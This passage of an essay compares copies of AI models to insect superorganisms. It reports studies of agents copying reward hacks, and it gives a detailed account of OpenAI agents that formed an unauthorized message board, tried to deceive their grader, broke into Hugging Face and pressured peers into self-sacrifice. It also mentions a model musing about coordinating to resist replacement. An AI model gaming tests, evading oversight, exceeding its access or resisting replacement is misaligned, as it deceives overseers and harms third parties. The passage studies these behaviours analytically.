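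4. Competition favors groups like this. As long as an emulation earns more than its hardware costs, owners will make more copies, until wages barely cover the hardware. Even a modest advantage in productivity then lets self-sacrificing groups outbid everyone else for computing power.
5. Superorganisms therefore make up most of the population, unless some worldwide authority prevents it.

Shulman thinks the second step, always working from a peak state, might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour, because human productivity varies so much with tiredness, boredom and distraction.

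An emulation might accept deletion for reasons other than kinship. In a survey that Shulman cites, at least a third of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives a "teletransporter", which destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere. An emulation with that view might think that being deleted and replaced by last night's backup is no worse than forgetting an evening. Another might accept deletion for a cause, as some soldiers accept death.

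Shulman also applies the argument to war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. This would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival. A superorganism could replace the lost members from saved states once it had rebuilt the hardware, so it might be much more willing to attack.

He also saw hope for enforcing treaties that people can't enforce now. Two rival superorganisms could staff joint inspection teams with copies from each side and regularly return them to their saved states, so that the inspectors couldn't carry secrets home. The same ability could also support a permanent dictatorship, with a loyal copy watching each resident.

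### Hanson's reply

Robin Hanson answered on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that Shulman underestimated the drawbacks of shared values and overestimated the benefits. As Hanson reads him, Shulman treats a mind's values as something like a small file, which takes almost no effort to copy into every part of a large system. Hanson doubts that anyone can separate values so neatly from the rest of a large mind. As parts of a system adapt to different circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a lot of work. He also suspects that pushing human minds further toward total loyalty would weaken something else, such as mental agility.

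He thinks a group can get most of the gains without shared values, through property rights, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree before it is copied that each copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. A group would need property rights anyway to protect itself from theft by outsiders, so extending them to dealings among its own copies would take little effort compared with keeping everyone's values the same. Even perfectly matched values don't guarantee good coordination, since members who want the same thing can still get in one another's way.

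His last objection concerns scale. The parts of one brain share values closely, members of a family or a firm less closely, and citizens of a nation less closely still. If emulations make it easier to share values, Hanson expects somewhat larger united groups, but he sees no particular reason for them to keep growing until one covers the world. He concedes that all the workers doing a certain range of tasks might be copies of one highly trained emulation, which would help them coordinate a bit better.

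A reader of the post commented that shared values help a superorganism only if they are the right values. If every emulation believes that the individual comes first, their agreement gives the group no advantage.

### From emulated brains to language models

The saved states that Shulman described are now ordinary practice. Because a deployed model's weights are frozen, each new conversation starts from the same state. The company can end a session without having to find a worker who consents to deletion. That removes much of the cost that Hanson expected, at least for dispositions that depend on the weights. If developers begin to train deployed copies separately on the job, the cost will return, along with the difficulty of merging what the copies have learned.

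Shulman's plan to test a state once and trust all its copies carries over less well to language models. An emulated accountant would bring a whole person's character and commitments to each job. A language model's behavior depends more on its context, so a test covers only the contexts the testers thought of. Deleting each copy after a short time prevents slow drift, but a bad instruction can still change its behavior in the first minute.

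Hanson's contracts also work poorly for AI copies. They suit parties that own something and care about their own future, as an emulated person presumably would. A typical AI copy owns nothing and stops when its task is done, so the threat of a fine has little effect. Operators instead restrict each copy's access, for example by giving it an account that can't delete other copies' files. This is closer to the honeybees' system than to contract law, because it makes the unwanted act useless or impossible.

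Shulman imagined groups of emulations that would compete by outbidding rivals for the hardware they run on. With today's models, AI developers collect the revenue and decide which models to run, so selection favors whatever customers and developers want. That may well include working smoothly with other copies, if customers buy teams of agents. It would also include accepting interruption and replacement, which suits both a superorganism and the people who need to be able to turn it off.

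Both men seem partly right about scale. Hanson's examples all come from systems that can't copy values exactly, whereas copies of a model have identical weights whether there are ten or ten million. But as a model's use grows, more people give it different instructions. A thousand copies that one operator has assigned to one proof may be highly cohesive, while ten million copies serving ten million customers have about as many goals as customers, unless the weights give them some aim that persists through those instructions.

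### What counts as one AI

So far, "member" has meant one running copy, but a copy might not treat itself as the unit whose interests matter. In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argues that people apply to AI an idea of the individual that fits humans much better. Each human has one body, one stream of memory and one set of motives, but these don't come as a single bundle in an AI system.

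Kulveit also considers the character, the stable personality that a model presents, in addition to the conversation, the weights and the model family. One set of weights can support several characters, such as a helpful assistant and a sneaky one. A character can also move to different weights if someone trains another model on enough of its conversations. Kulveit compares this to a Tibetan lama raised from childhood as the reincarnation of an earlier one. Most broadly, he suggests treating all of today's leading models as a loose collective, because they have learned from similar data in similar ways.

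Self-preservation would mean different things depending on what an AI identifies with. An AI that identified with its weights might resist their replacement. One that identified with a character might try to get its conversations into the next model's training data, while one that identified with a whole family of models might see replacement as growing older. Copies that identified with the collective might give up individual members as readily as a hive gives up bees. Researchers have since found that telling a model to adopt one of these identities can change its behavior as much as giving it different goals.

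Kulveit warns of two opposite mistakes. People may credit AI with more stable goals than it has, because they expect it to be as consistent as a person. They may also overlook cooperation between systems that look separate. Many safety proposals have AI systems check or compete with one another, which relies on the systems being separate players. To show how this can fail, he suggests fencing with a toothpick in each hand. A real fight is difficult because the person knows what each hand will do.

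Comparing copies to a person's two hands overstates how closely today's copies are connected. One brain controls both hands and knows what each is about to do, but two copies of a model have no such link by default. This is how Anthropic's instances could come into real conflict.

### A copy's choice as evidence about its twins

Kulveit describes one way copies may be able to cooperate without communicating. If a copy knows that another has the same weights and faces the same situation, it can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. This reasoning follows from evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the best expected outcome, counting the choice itself as evidence.

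A small calculation shows how similar the copies have to be. Suppose each of two copies cares only about its own task and can help the other by giving up c to provide a benefit of b. Let q be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice.

- If a copy helps, it pays c and receives b with probability q. Its expected result is qb − c.
- If it refuses, it pays nothing and receives b only if the other chooses differently. Its expected result is (1 − q)b.

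Helping comes out ahead when

(2q − 1) × b > c

This condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with 2q − 1 in place of relatedness. That factor is 0, as for strangers, if the other's choice is no more predictable than a coin toss (q = 1/2), and 1, as for clones, if the two always choose alike. With b = 2 and c = 1, a copy should help if it expects the other to make the same choice more than 75% of the time. The similarity to Hamilton's rule is partly to be expected, because Ratnieks and Wenseleers define relatedness as a correlation in genes or behavior, and note that behavior can be correlated for non-genetic reasons.

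The two rules work for different reasons. A gene for helping spreads among ants that never think about their sisters' choices. The rule for copies applies only to a copy that reasons this way, and many philosophers think it shouldn't. Under causal decision theory, the main rival view, a copy should count only the effects of its choice. Its choice can't change the other copy's computation, and refusing to help saves c whatever the other does. So two copies that care only about their own tasks would both refuse, and both would end up worse off than if both had helped.

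Even a copy that accepts the evidential argument has to recognize when it is dealing with another copy. Argentine ants can use scent, but copies have no built-in equivalent. A copy has to rely on a label from the operator, the other system's claims or a familiar writing style, and a different model could imitate the claims and the style. Differences in context also lower q. In the warehouse deal, the buyer's copy and the seller's copy have the same weights, but one is told to push the price down and the other to push it up.

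A high q can just as easily produce conflict. Copies that respond alike may all try to shut down an unknown process that interferes with their work. Anthropic's instances did something like this before they worked out what they were dealing with. Similar choices lead to cooperation only when the copies recognize the similarity and take it into account.

Kulveit's essay offers some evidence that models can think along these lines. When someone asked Claude Opus what it might do if it were going to be replaced by an AI trained to promote militaristic nationalism, its ideas included coordinating with other systems or instances that shared its ethical commitments, though it doubted that it could carry out its ideas. ChatGPT 4.5 wrote stories for the essay in which separate AI assistants nudge researchers in the same direction without communicating. The models wrote this in answer to prompts about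 AI identity, so it is evidence that they can produce such reasoning but very weak evidence that they would act on it. In actual tasks, Anthropic's instances fought one another, whereas in July 2026 some agents risked their own tasks for the sake of their group.

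## Weaknesses that identical members share

A honeybee queen mates with many males, even though this makes her workers less closely related and gives them more reason to fight. *Experimental increase of worker diversity benefits brood production in ants* notes that mating also exposes her to disease and predators. Biologists therefore suspected that genetic diversity has benefits for the colony that outweigh these drawbacks. Experiments have found such benefits, but copies of an AI model can't get them in the same way because their weights are identical.

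### What variety does for a colony

In *Genetic Diversity May Be the Key to New Honey Bee Colony Success*, Mattila and Seeley (2007) compared honeybee colonies with many fathers to colonies with one. They inseminated 12 queens with sperm from 15 males each and nine with sperm from a single male each, according to *Genetic diversity in honeybee colonies boosts productivity* (2007). In early June they made the hives swarm, so that each queen had to start a new colony with a similar number of workers.

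After two weeks, the diverse colonies had built 30% more comb and stored 39% more food than the uniform ones. By the end of the summer, they had five times as many bees. All nine uniform colonies had starved by December, while about three of the 12 diverse ones lived for at least a year. If the three survivors had been random, all of them would have been diverse about one time in six, so the difference in growth is stronger evidence than the difference in survival.

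Later studies support this. NC State reported that 48% of commercial colonies survived when the queen had mated at least seven times, compared with 17% of the rest. *Honey Bee Colonies Headed by Hyperpolyandrous Queens Have Improved Brood Rearing Efficiency* (Delaplane, Pietravalle and colleagues, 2015) compared colonies whose queens had received sperm from 15, 30 or 60 males. Colonies with 30 or 60 fathers raised more brood per bee, and fewer of their samples contained parasitic mites.

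Variety among workers makes a colony's response steadier. Bees cool their nest by fanning their wings. If every worker started fanning at the same temperature, the nest would cool too far, all the workers would stop, and the nest would heat up again. When workers start at different temperatures, the fanning builds up gradually. *Honey bee nest thermoregulation* (2004) reports that brood nests in colonies with several fathers had more stable temperatures, partly for this reason.

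Genetic diversity can also help against disease. Hughes and Boomsma (2004), in *Genetic Diversity and Disease Resistance in Leaf-Cutting Ant Societies*, exposed small groups of leafcutter ants to a parasite. At a low dose, groups with high genetic diversity resisted it significantly better than groups with low diversity. At a high dose there was no difference, presumably because that dose overwhelmed even the hardiest ants. Some species, such as the clonal raider ant, manage without this protection.

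### How ants stop an infection

Ants live crowded together, so one sick worker can infect many others. Their first defense is grooming, which removes fungal spores from a nestmate's body and coats it with a disinfecting poison. If the fungus still gets inside, the colony can destroy the infected ant to protect itself.

Pull, Ugelvig and colleagues (2018), in *Destructive disinfection of infected brood prevents systemic disease spread in ant colonies*, watched garden ants destroy infected pupae, the immobile stage between larva and adult. The fungus in their experiment takes a day or two to get through an insect's outer layer. It then grows inside without being contagious, kills its host and releases millions of new spores. While the infection was still harmless to them, workers pulled some of the exposed pupae out of their cocoons, bit holes in them and sprayed them with formic acid. Of the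 pupae they pulled out, 85% had an infection that would have gone on to release spores, compared with 25% of those they left alone.

Worker ants find infected pupae by smell. When researchers washed infected pupae in a solvent that removes scent chemicals, workers took 72% fewer of them out of their cocoons. *Altruistic disease signalling in ant colonies* (Dawson, Hoenigsberger and colleagues, 2025) reports that infected worker pupae produce more of two scent chemicals, but only when adult workers are nearby, and that this signal leads the workers to kill them. Infected queen pupae gave no such signal, apparently because their stronger immune systems were bringing the infection under control.

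### Copies that miss the same errors

Copies of a model have the same blind spots. If a misleading report convinces one copy that a bankrupt company is sound, it will probably convince the next copy that reads it. Operators usually add some randomness to a model's choice of words, so copies don't always give identical answers, but this changes their wording more than their judgment.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured how strongly the errors of AI models correlate, using 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. Each model judged every item several times. The errors of repeated runs of one model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1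 that they always coincide. Letting three runs of the same model vote gave almost no improvement. For models from different families, the correlation was about 0.6.

Even an enormous committee can't vote away errors that its members share. In Li and Hai's simplest model, if each member is right with probability p and the correlation between members is ρ, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

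Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation. A single member with p = 0.8 is wrong 20% of the time. With ρ = 0.6, an infinite committee of such members is still wrong 14% of the time, and with ρ = 0.84, 18% of the time. Only if the errors were independent would the error rate fall to zero.

Shared errors also limit what copies gain from trying a task repeatedly. Suppose that each copy succeeds on 30% of tasks overall, but 35% of tasks defeat every copy. All the successes then fall among the other 65%, where a copy succeeds with probability 0.30 ÷ 0.65, or about 46%. If the copies' failures are independent within that group, n copies solve this share of all tasks:

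0.65 × (1 − 0.54ⁿ)

| Copies | Tasks solved if all failures are independent | Tasks solved if 35% defeat every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 46% |
| 5 | 83% | 62% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 65% |

Ten copies can solve almost all the tasks that a hundred could, and a million would still fail on the remaining 35%. Those tasks require a better model, a different model or new information.

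Copies are also poor at checking one another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. This problem is most severe when a copy grades another copy.

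Discussion among agents may not help either. In *POIROT* (2026), agents tried to identify which part of a system had caused a failure. When they read one another's assessments before voting, they became more unanimous in all nine setups but no more accurate. On one set of cases, sharing assessments turned about half of the verdicts from right to wrong and corrected none.

Models can resemble one another in their ideas as well as their errors. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that when 25 models wrote metaphors about time, nearly all the answers compared it to either a river or a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the test with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers and a weaver in only 13.6%, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many rarer images, such as candles and glaciers,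 also appeared. They dispute the two clusters but not the dominance of the river. Neither study compared the models with people, who have likened time to a river since antiquity, so the models may be no less original than people.

### Can an operator create variety?

An operator could give copies different roles, such as optimist and skeptic, or train some of them further. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested roles on seven sets of questions. With voting, matching the accuracy of 16 identical agents took eight agents with different roles, four from different models, or two that differed in both.

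Giving agents different roles reduced the number of agents needed but hardly raised the best accuracy that a team of any size could reach. The best accuracy was 65.5% for identical agents, 66.0% for agents that differed only in role, 71.5% for agents from different models, and 76.9% for agents that differed in both model and role. All the models were small, with 7 to 8 billion weights, so larger ones may benefit more from roles.

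Changing the prompt also had a limited effect on the metaphors models wrote in Schaeffer and colleagues' study. When the models were told to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly.

Further training makes the copies' weights differ but may leave their old mistakes in place. In Kim and colleagues' data, two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Training that adds new skills should help more, since a model specialized in law and one specialized in chemistry can solve different problems.

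Using another company's model is a more promising remedy. If two models each fail on 35% of tasks, both fail on about 12% (0.35 × 0.35) if their failures are independent, and on 35% if they fail on the same tasks. The measured correlations suggest that real pairs fall between these extremes. When the models disagree, someone still has to recognize the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

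Assigning copies different roles probably helps most when the roles also give them different information. A copy that runs a program can find a fault that ten copies reading the code would all miss. An operator who varies the copies' weights, however, gives up some of the advantages of identical copies, such as exchanging internal states directly and having only one model to test.

### How cheating spreads between agents

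Copies can make the same mistake without any contact with each other. Contact adds another danger, because one copy's work can change how another copy behaves once it enters that copy's context.

Vaid studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), with 17 experiments on 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. Vaid registered the designs in advance and used six commercial models, though about four-fifths of the agents ran on one of them, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a set of tests, one of which was faulty, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code to fit a particular test, and told them to stop and explain why if they couldn't finish the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating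 if it broke these rules to make the faulty test pass.

Agents that worked alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds and gave each team a shared file of the code its members had submitted in the previous round. Software labeled code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. Once a teammate's accepted cheat appeared in the file, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of agents when the file held only honest work.

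In the opening round, 33% of team members cheated, even though the file was still empty and gave them no example to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with four of 68 team members working without it.

An accepted cheat could spread because agents take its acceptance as permission or because they can copy its working code. Vaid's results support both explanations. When a line in the file stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so approval mattered, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the file cheated anyway.

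Ants destroy an infected pupa before it can release spores, whereas the reviewer's rejection left the cheat in the file, where other agents could read it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread. Replacing the exposed agent seems to help. On a new problem with an empty file, agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. Fresh agents that took over with only the first agent's notes cheated 39% of the time.

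Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent worked on a problem for five rounds and saw the latest code of six neighbors, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. On the first problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so cheating doesn't spread on every task.

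Early warnings limited cheating. When honest agents in the networks warned that the test was faulty, cheating reached only 12%. In a separate experiment on small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% cheated after the same warning if the file had already labeled the cheat as accepted.

The results differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases, and each time it reported the faulty test and did not copy the cheat. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, so mixing those models in one team would probably not have stopped the spread. Claude models may not always do better, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier one copied cheats far more often than a GPT model. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with a faulty test,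 so the 94% does not estimate how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

Cheating has also spread without anyone planting it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents working on mathematical proofs. After one agent found a flaw in the software that checked the proofs, the system automatically added that agent's false proofs to a shared library, where others looking for good techniques found them. The group "solved" its last 34 problems in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating. Bad behavior also seems to have spread among OpenAI's agents through a message board in July 2026, though the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that those agents may already have been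 looking for ways to cheat.

### Whom uniformity helps

Copies with identical weights share the same flaws, which gives an advantage to whoever finds a flaw first. An attacker can work out a misleading input on one copy and then use it on all the others. A developer can retrain the model and load the new weights onto all its own machines, or withdraw the model. Beekeepers cannot cure a hive in a similar way because they cannot change every bee's genes at once.

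A small change in training can sometimes correct how every later copy of a model behaves. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a web page, quotes research on models that learned to cheat during training and then began to misbehave in other ways. The researchers prevented the wider misbehavior by adding one line to the training instructions, which told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The page's author objects that rewording a prompt is not a real fix. The added line also left the cheating itself in place.

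A developer's corrections don't reach copies of openly released weights that other people run. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the old version, and an attacker can study it for as long as necessary. If only the developer runs a model, it can switch off every copy, but this would stop work at hospitals and banks that depend on the model, unless they have another one ready.

Studying one copy shows how all of them behave, but only in the situations tested. If a model does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 conversations would miss it about 90% of the time, yet a million copies holding one conversation each would do it about 100 times. Similarly, someone who tested each of Vaid's agents alone would have seen 7% cheat and might not have guessed that 94% would do so after seeing a cheat that had been accepted.

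A shared flaw is most dangerous when it is a harmful disposition. In an insect colony, a selfish mutation starts in one individual, and nestmates without it can police that individual. If training gives a model a tendency to seek power in certain circumstances, every copy has that tendency from the start, including any copies assigned to watch the others. A human reviewer or a monitor built on a different model is less likely to share it. A faulty correction can reach every copy as quickly as a good one, so a developer has reason to load new weights onto a few machines first and keep the old model running on the rest.

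## What large groups of AI agents have done so far

A team of AI agents can do far better than a single agent or far worse, depending on the job. Earlier comparisons were hard to interpret because the teams often had different instructions, tools or computing budgets from the single agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, held all three constant across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The tasks covered web browsing, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, software engineering and work at a command line. Besides testing agents alone, the researchers tried four kinds of team:

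- Independent: the agents work without contact, and software combines their results at the end.
- Centralized: the agents report to a coordinator.
- Decentralized: the agents exchange messages as equals.
- Hybrid: the agents have a coordinator but can also message one another.

### Which jobs gain from more agents

Teams gained the most in financial analysis, where centralized teams scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. In web browsing, decentralized teams scored 9.2% higher. In planning, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower. These are relative changes, so if a single agent solved 40 out of 100 planning problems, the teams would have solved 12 to 24.

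The results differ because some work divides more easily. Several agents can look up a company's sales, costs and debts separately and combine the answers later. In a plan, each step depends on the steps before it, so an agent that takes over halfway has to learn from incomplete messages what a single agent would already know. Messages also use up tokens, and a team had no more tokens than a single agent did. Teams also did worse on jobs that needed many tools, because each agent's share of the tokens was too small for it to use the tools well.

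Independent agents amplified errors in their working steps 17.2-fold, because nothing stopped one agent's mistake from reaching the final result. When a coordinator checked the work before combining it, the amplification was 4.4-fold.

Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Those tasks left less room for improvement, and coordination still added overhead. The threshold is approximate, since the statistical model behind it explains about 37% of the variation in results. The model was better at predicting which team structure would work best, and was right for 87% of the configurations held out for testing.

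All these figures describe how best to divide a fixed budget. Ten agents that share one agent's budget get a tenth of it each, but an operator with spare chips can give each of the ten a full budget. The study therefore doesn't show how much more a population of copies could do if its hardware grew with its size.

Extra agents can use more tokens than their contribution justifies, even without a fixed budget. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) takes its title from a 1975 book in which the software engineer Fred Brooks argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later. The study varied the number of agents that built an application together. The average number of tokens per agent fell until teams reached about eight agents and then rose, so beyond that point total token use grew faster than the team. The study measured different things from Kim, Gu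 and colleagues' comparison, and token counts don't measure the quality of a team's work. But both studies suggest that an operator can't estimate a team's output by multiplying one agent's output by the number of agents.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Some of the most successful large teams of agents have formalized mathematical proofs by translating them into Lean, a programming language precise enough for a computer to check every step. A team can formalize a long proof much faster than one agent could, because the proof consists of thousands of smaller statements that different agents can prove separately.

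In September 2026, dozens of Claude agents under one researcher formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 theorems, or almost two a minute. The final proof used all but about 800 of those theorems.

The agents coordinated through Prove2Me, a platform that members of DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, helped build. DAPLab (2026) describes a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. The platform tracks which theorems depend on which others, and people and agents can work on different parts at once. An agent can use a statement from another part of the tree without reading the reasoning behind it, so the agents need to communicate much less than the planning teams did.

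The 1,000-agent team that Martin describes later formalized the same theorem with a newer model and general tools. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions that the theorem was formalized in 30 hours during testing, probably in this run. If so, a team perhaps 10 to 40 times as large finished about nine times as fast. The comparison can't isolate the effect of team size because the model also changed, but it provides no evidence that speed rises in proportion to the number of agents.

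Axiom Math, a company that develops AI for mathematics, worked on an even longer proof, the classification of finite simple groups. These groups are the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof fills about 15,000 pages written by around 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, along with many minor ones, and produced a new result in group theory.

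People directed this project closely. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues list 31 human contributors and publish the blueprint for the proof that they gave the agents at the start. The agents also had decades of published mathematics to follow.

Lean reduces the error problem that independent teams had in Kim, Gu and colleagues' study. It rejects an invalid step regardless of which agent wrote it, so a mistake can't slip into another agent's proof, and agents don't have to trust one another or argue about who is right. However, Lean can't check whether a definition means what mathematicians intend, so someone still has to confirm that the agents have proved the right statement. The checking software also has to be sound. The DeepMind agents described earlier found a flaw in theirs, and false proofs then spread through the group.

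The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem thinks the September result shows a great deal about what formalization can now do but nothing about mathematics. These projects are similarly limited as evidence about teams. They show that large groups of agents can carry out an enormous job when people have chosen the goal and a computer can check each part, but most work in companies and governments has no such check.

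### A message board that nobody planned

Anthropic observed in August 2026 that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools that take a request and return a result, but struggle with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear ranking. In July, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents had dealt with one another as peers, without the company's permission, and had managed better than this observation suggests.

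Starting July 7, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skill. Each agent had to obtain a secret string, called a flag, by using a particular flaw in a program. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone. Many had an impossible task, since the test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken through the intended flaw.

The fullest account of what happened comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates the investigation covered, agreed with them on seven questions, and gave feedback on their drafts. It could also remove any non-public information from the report.

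The investigators couldn't run the main model, and they had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long. They relied on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read most of this material. Sol had also taken part in the events, and the investigators caught it making errors and often adopting the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing. They warn that it may have made those agents seem better coordinated than they were. The records cover a little over 90% of the activity on the message board, but some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts as tests, and the investigators can't rule out tampering they missed. The counts below are therefore more reliable than the interpretations of what particular agents were doing.

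On the evening of July 8, an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could leave messages in a store of software packages that other agents also used, and it posted one asking for ideas. Other agents found the message while using the store for their own work, and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 90% of these agents were copies of one internal research model, and about 10% were copies of Sol.

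The agent that started the board apparently didn't realize it had done so. It reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

Agents had used an earlier board like this one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates its earliest known message to May 12, during training, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file. OpenAI accidentally erased that board when it rebuilt the store in early July, and agents created a new one within days. According to OpenAI, unauthorized contact often began when an agent left a note or file, usually to aid its own memory, and other agents found it.

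Only a small fraction of the agents in the test joined the board, and they were not a typical sample. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents that drove the events also had unusually large reasoning budgets. The case shows what some agents did when they were stuck and had plenty of time, but not what share of agents would do the same in ordinary work.

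### The mistake behind the effort

Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without using the intended flaw. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded from it that the grader would check this.

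The agents therefore spent days looking for ways to deceive a check that did not exist. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by improper means, because they expected the grader to fail it. About 700 agents, about 95% of them copies of the internal model, joined a break-in at another company, Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the grading worked, though none of these efforts could improve their scores.

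An agent working alone could have made the same mistake, but newcomers to the board read it as established fact. The agent that later became the main coordinator received a file of findings and a warning that the grader was strict when it arrived. As more agents built on that assumption, more of the work on the board seemed to support it. Similarly, army ants that lose contact with their column sometimes follow one another's scent in a circle until they die, because each ant strengthens the trail that misleads the next.

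The agents did not believe everything they read. When one agent predicted from very little evidence that their virtual computers would soon restart, others pointed out that the prediction had failed. They couldn't test the belief about the grader this way, because an agent stopped running once it submitted its answer.

### How the agents organized themselves

The main coordinator had the same task as the agent that started the board, but a much larger budget. It introduced itself about ten hours after the first message and asked for notes, and the older agent handed over its work. The coordinator decided to build a way to delegate instead of doing everything itself. It then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active.

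The coordinator made only 10% of the assignments, but its influence was wider because agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on to others. Wijk and colleagues traced the assignments of 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Still, the group had only a leader of sorts and did not depend on it the way Anthropic's 1,000-agent team depended on its leader.

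Agents divided the labor by goal. In three large projects, agents tried to change the programs under test, the records of the agents' actions, or the grading. Other agents maintained shared tools, looked for useful information or coordinated the rest. Some teamed up with others that had exactly the same task. Agents offered their expertise in return for help elsewhere, and most shared what they found even when this didn't help with their own tasks.

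Some experiments could ruin the task of the agent that ran them. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find volunteers, and the recruiters looked for agents with little budget left because they had less to lose. In Hamilton's rule, this would be a low cost, c. Similarly, the oldest workers in an ant colony take on the most dangerous jobs.

The recruiters also applied pressure. They told one reluctant agent that it was already poisoned, so its score was worthless, but that the information it could provide would save hundreds of others, and it agreed. Another still had a very large budget and worried that ending its run early would ruin its chances, but it gave in after its peers urged it to make the sacrifice. A third tried an experiment at a peer's request and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others declared the loss permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

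At least one agent was unwilling to lose its task. It had invented a way for agents that had finished to send the group information about the grader, and several others tried it at some risk to themselves. When the inventor's turn came, it estimated the danger, decided the benefit was too small, and withdrew.

The agents also developed rules for working together:

- HOLD asked others to wait before changing something.
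- VETO blocked a proposal.
- STOP told others to end an action.
- An "owner" had charge of a shared resource.

These rules sometimes worked as well as they might in a human office. One agent noticed that a shared file had disappeared and its owner wasn't answering. The agent had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up how a teammate had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and then restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the agent. In another case, an agent asked whether it could email a real person to request data. A second agent vetoed the idea on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed.

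In other cases, agents followed only the form of the rules. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Another reacted angrily when it found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD. OpenAI quotes a complaint that one agent's programs were blocking everyone else's and that it had ignored requests to pause.

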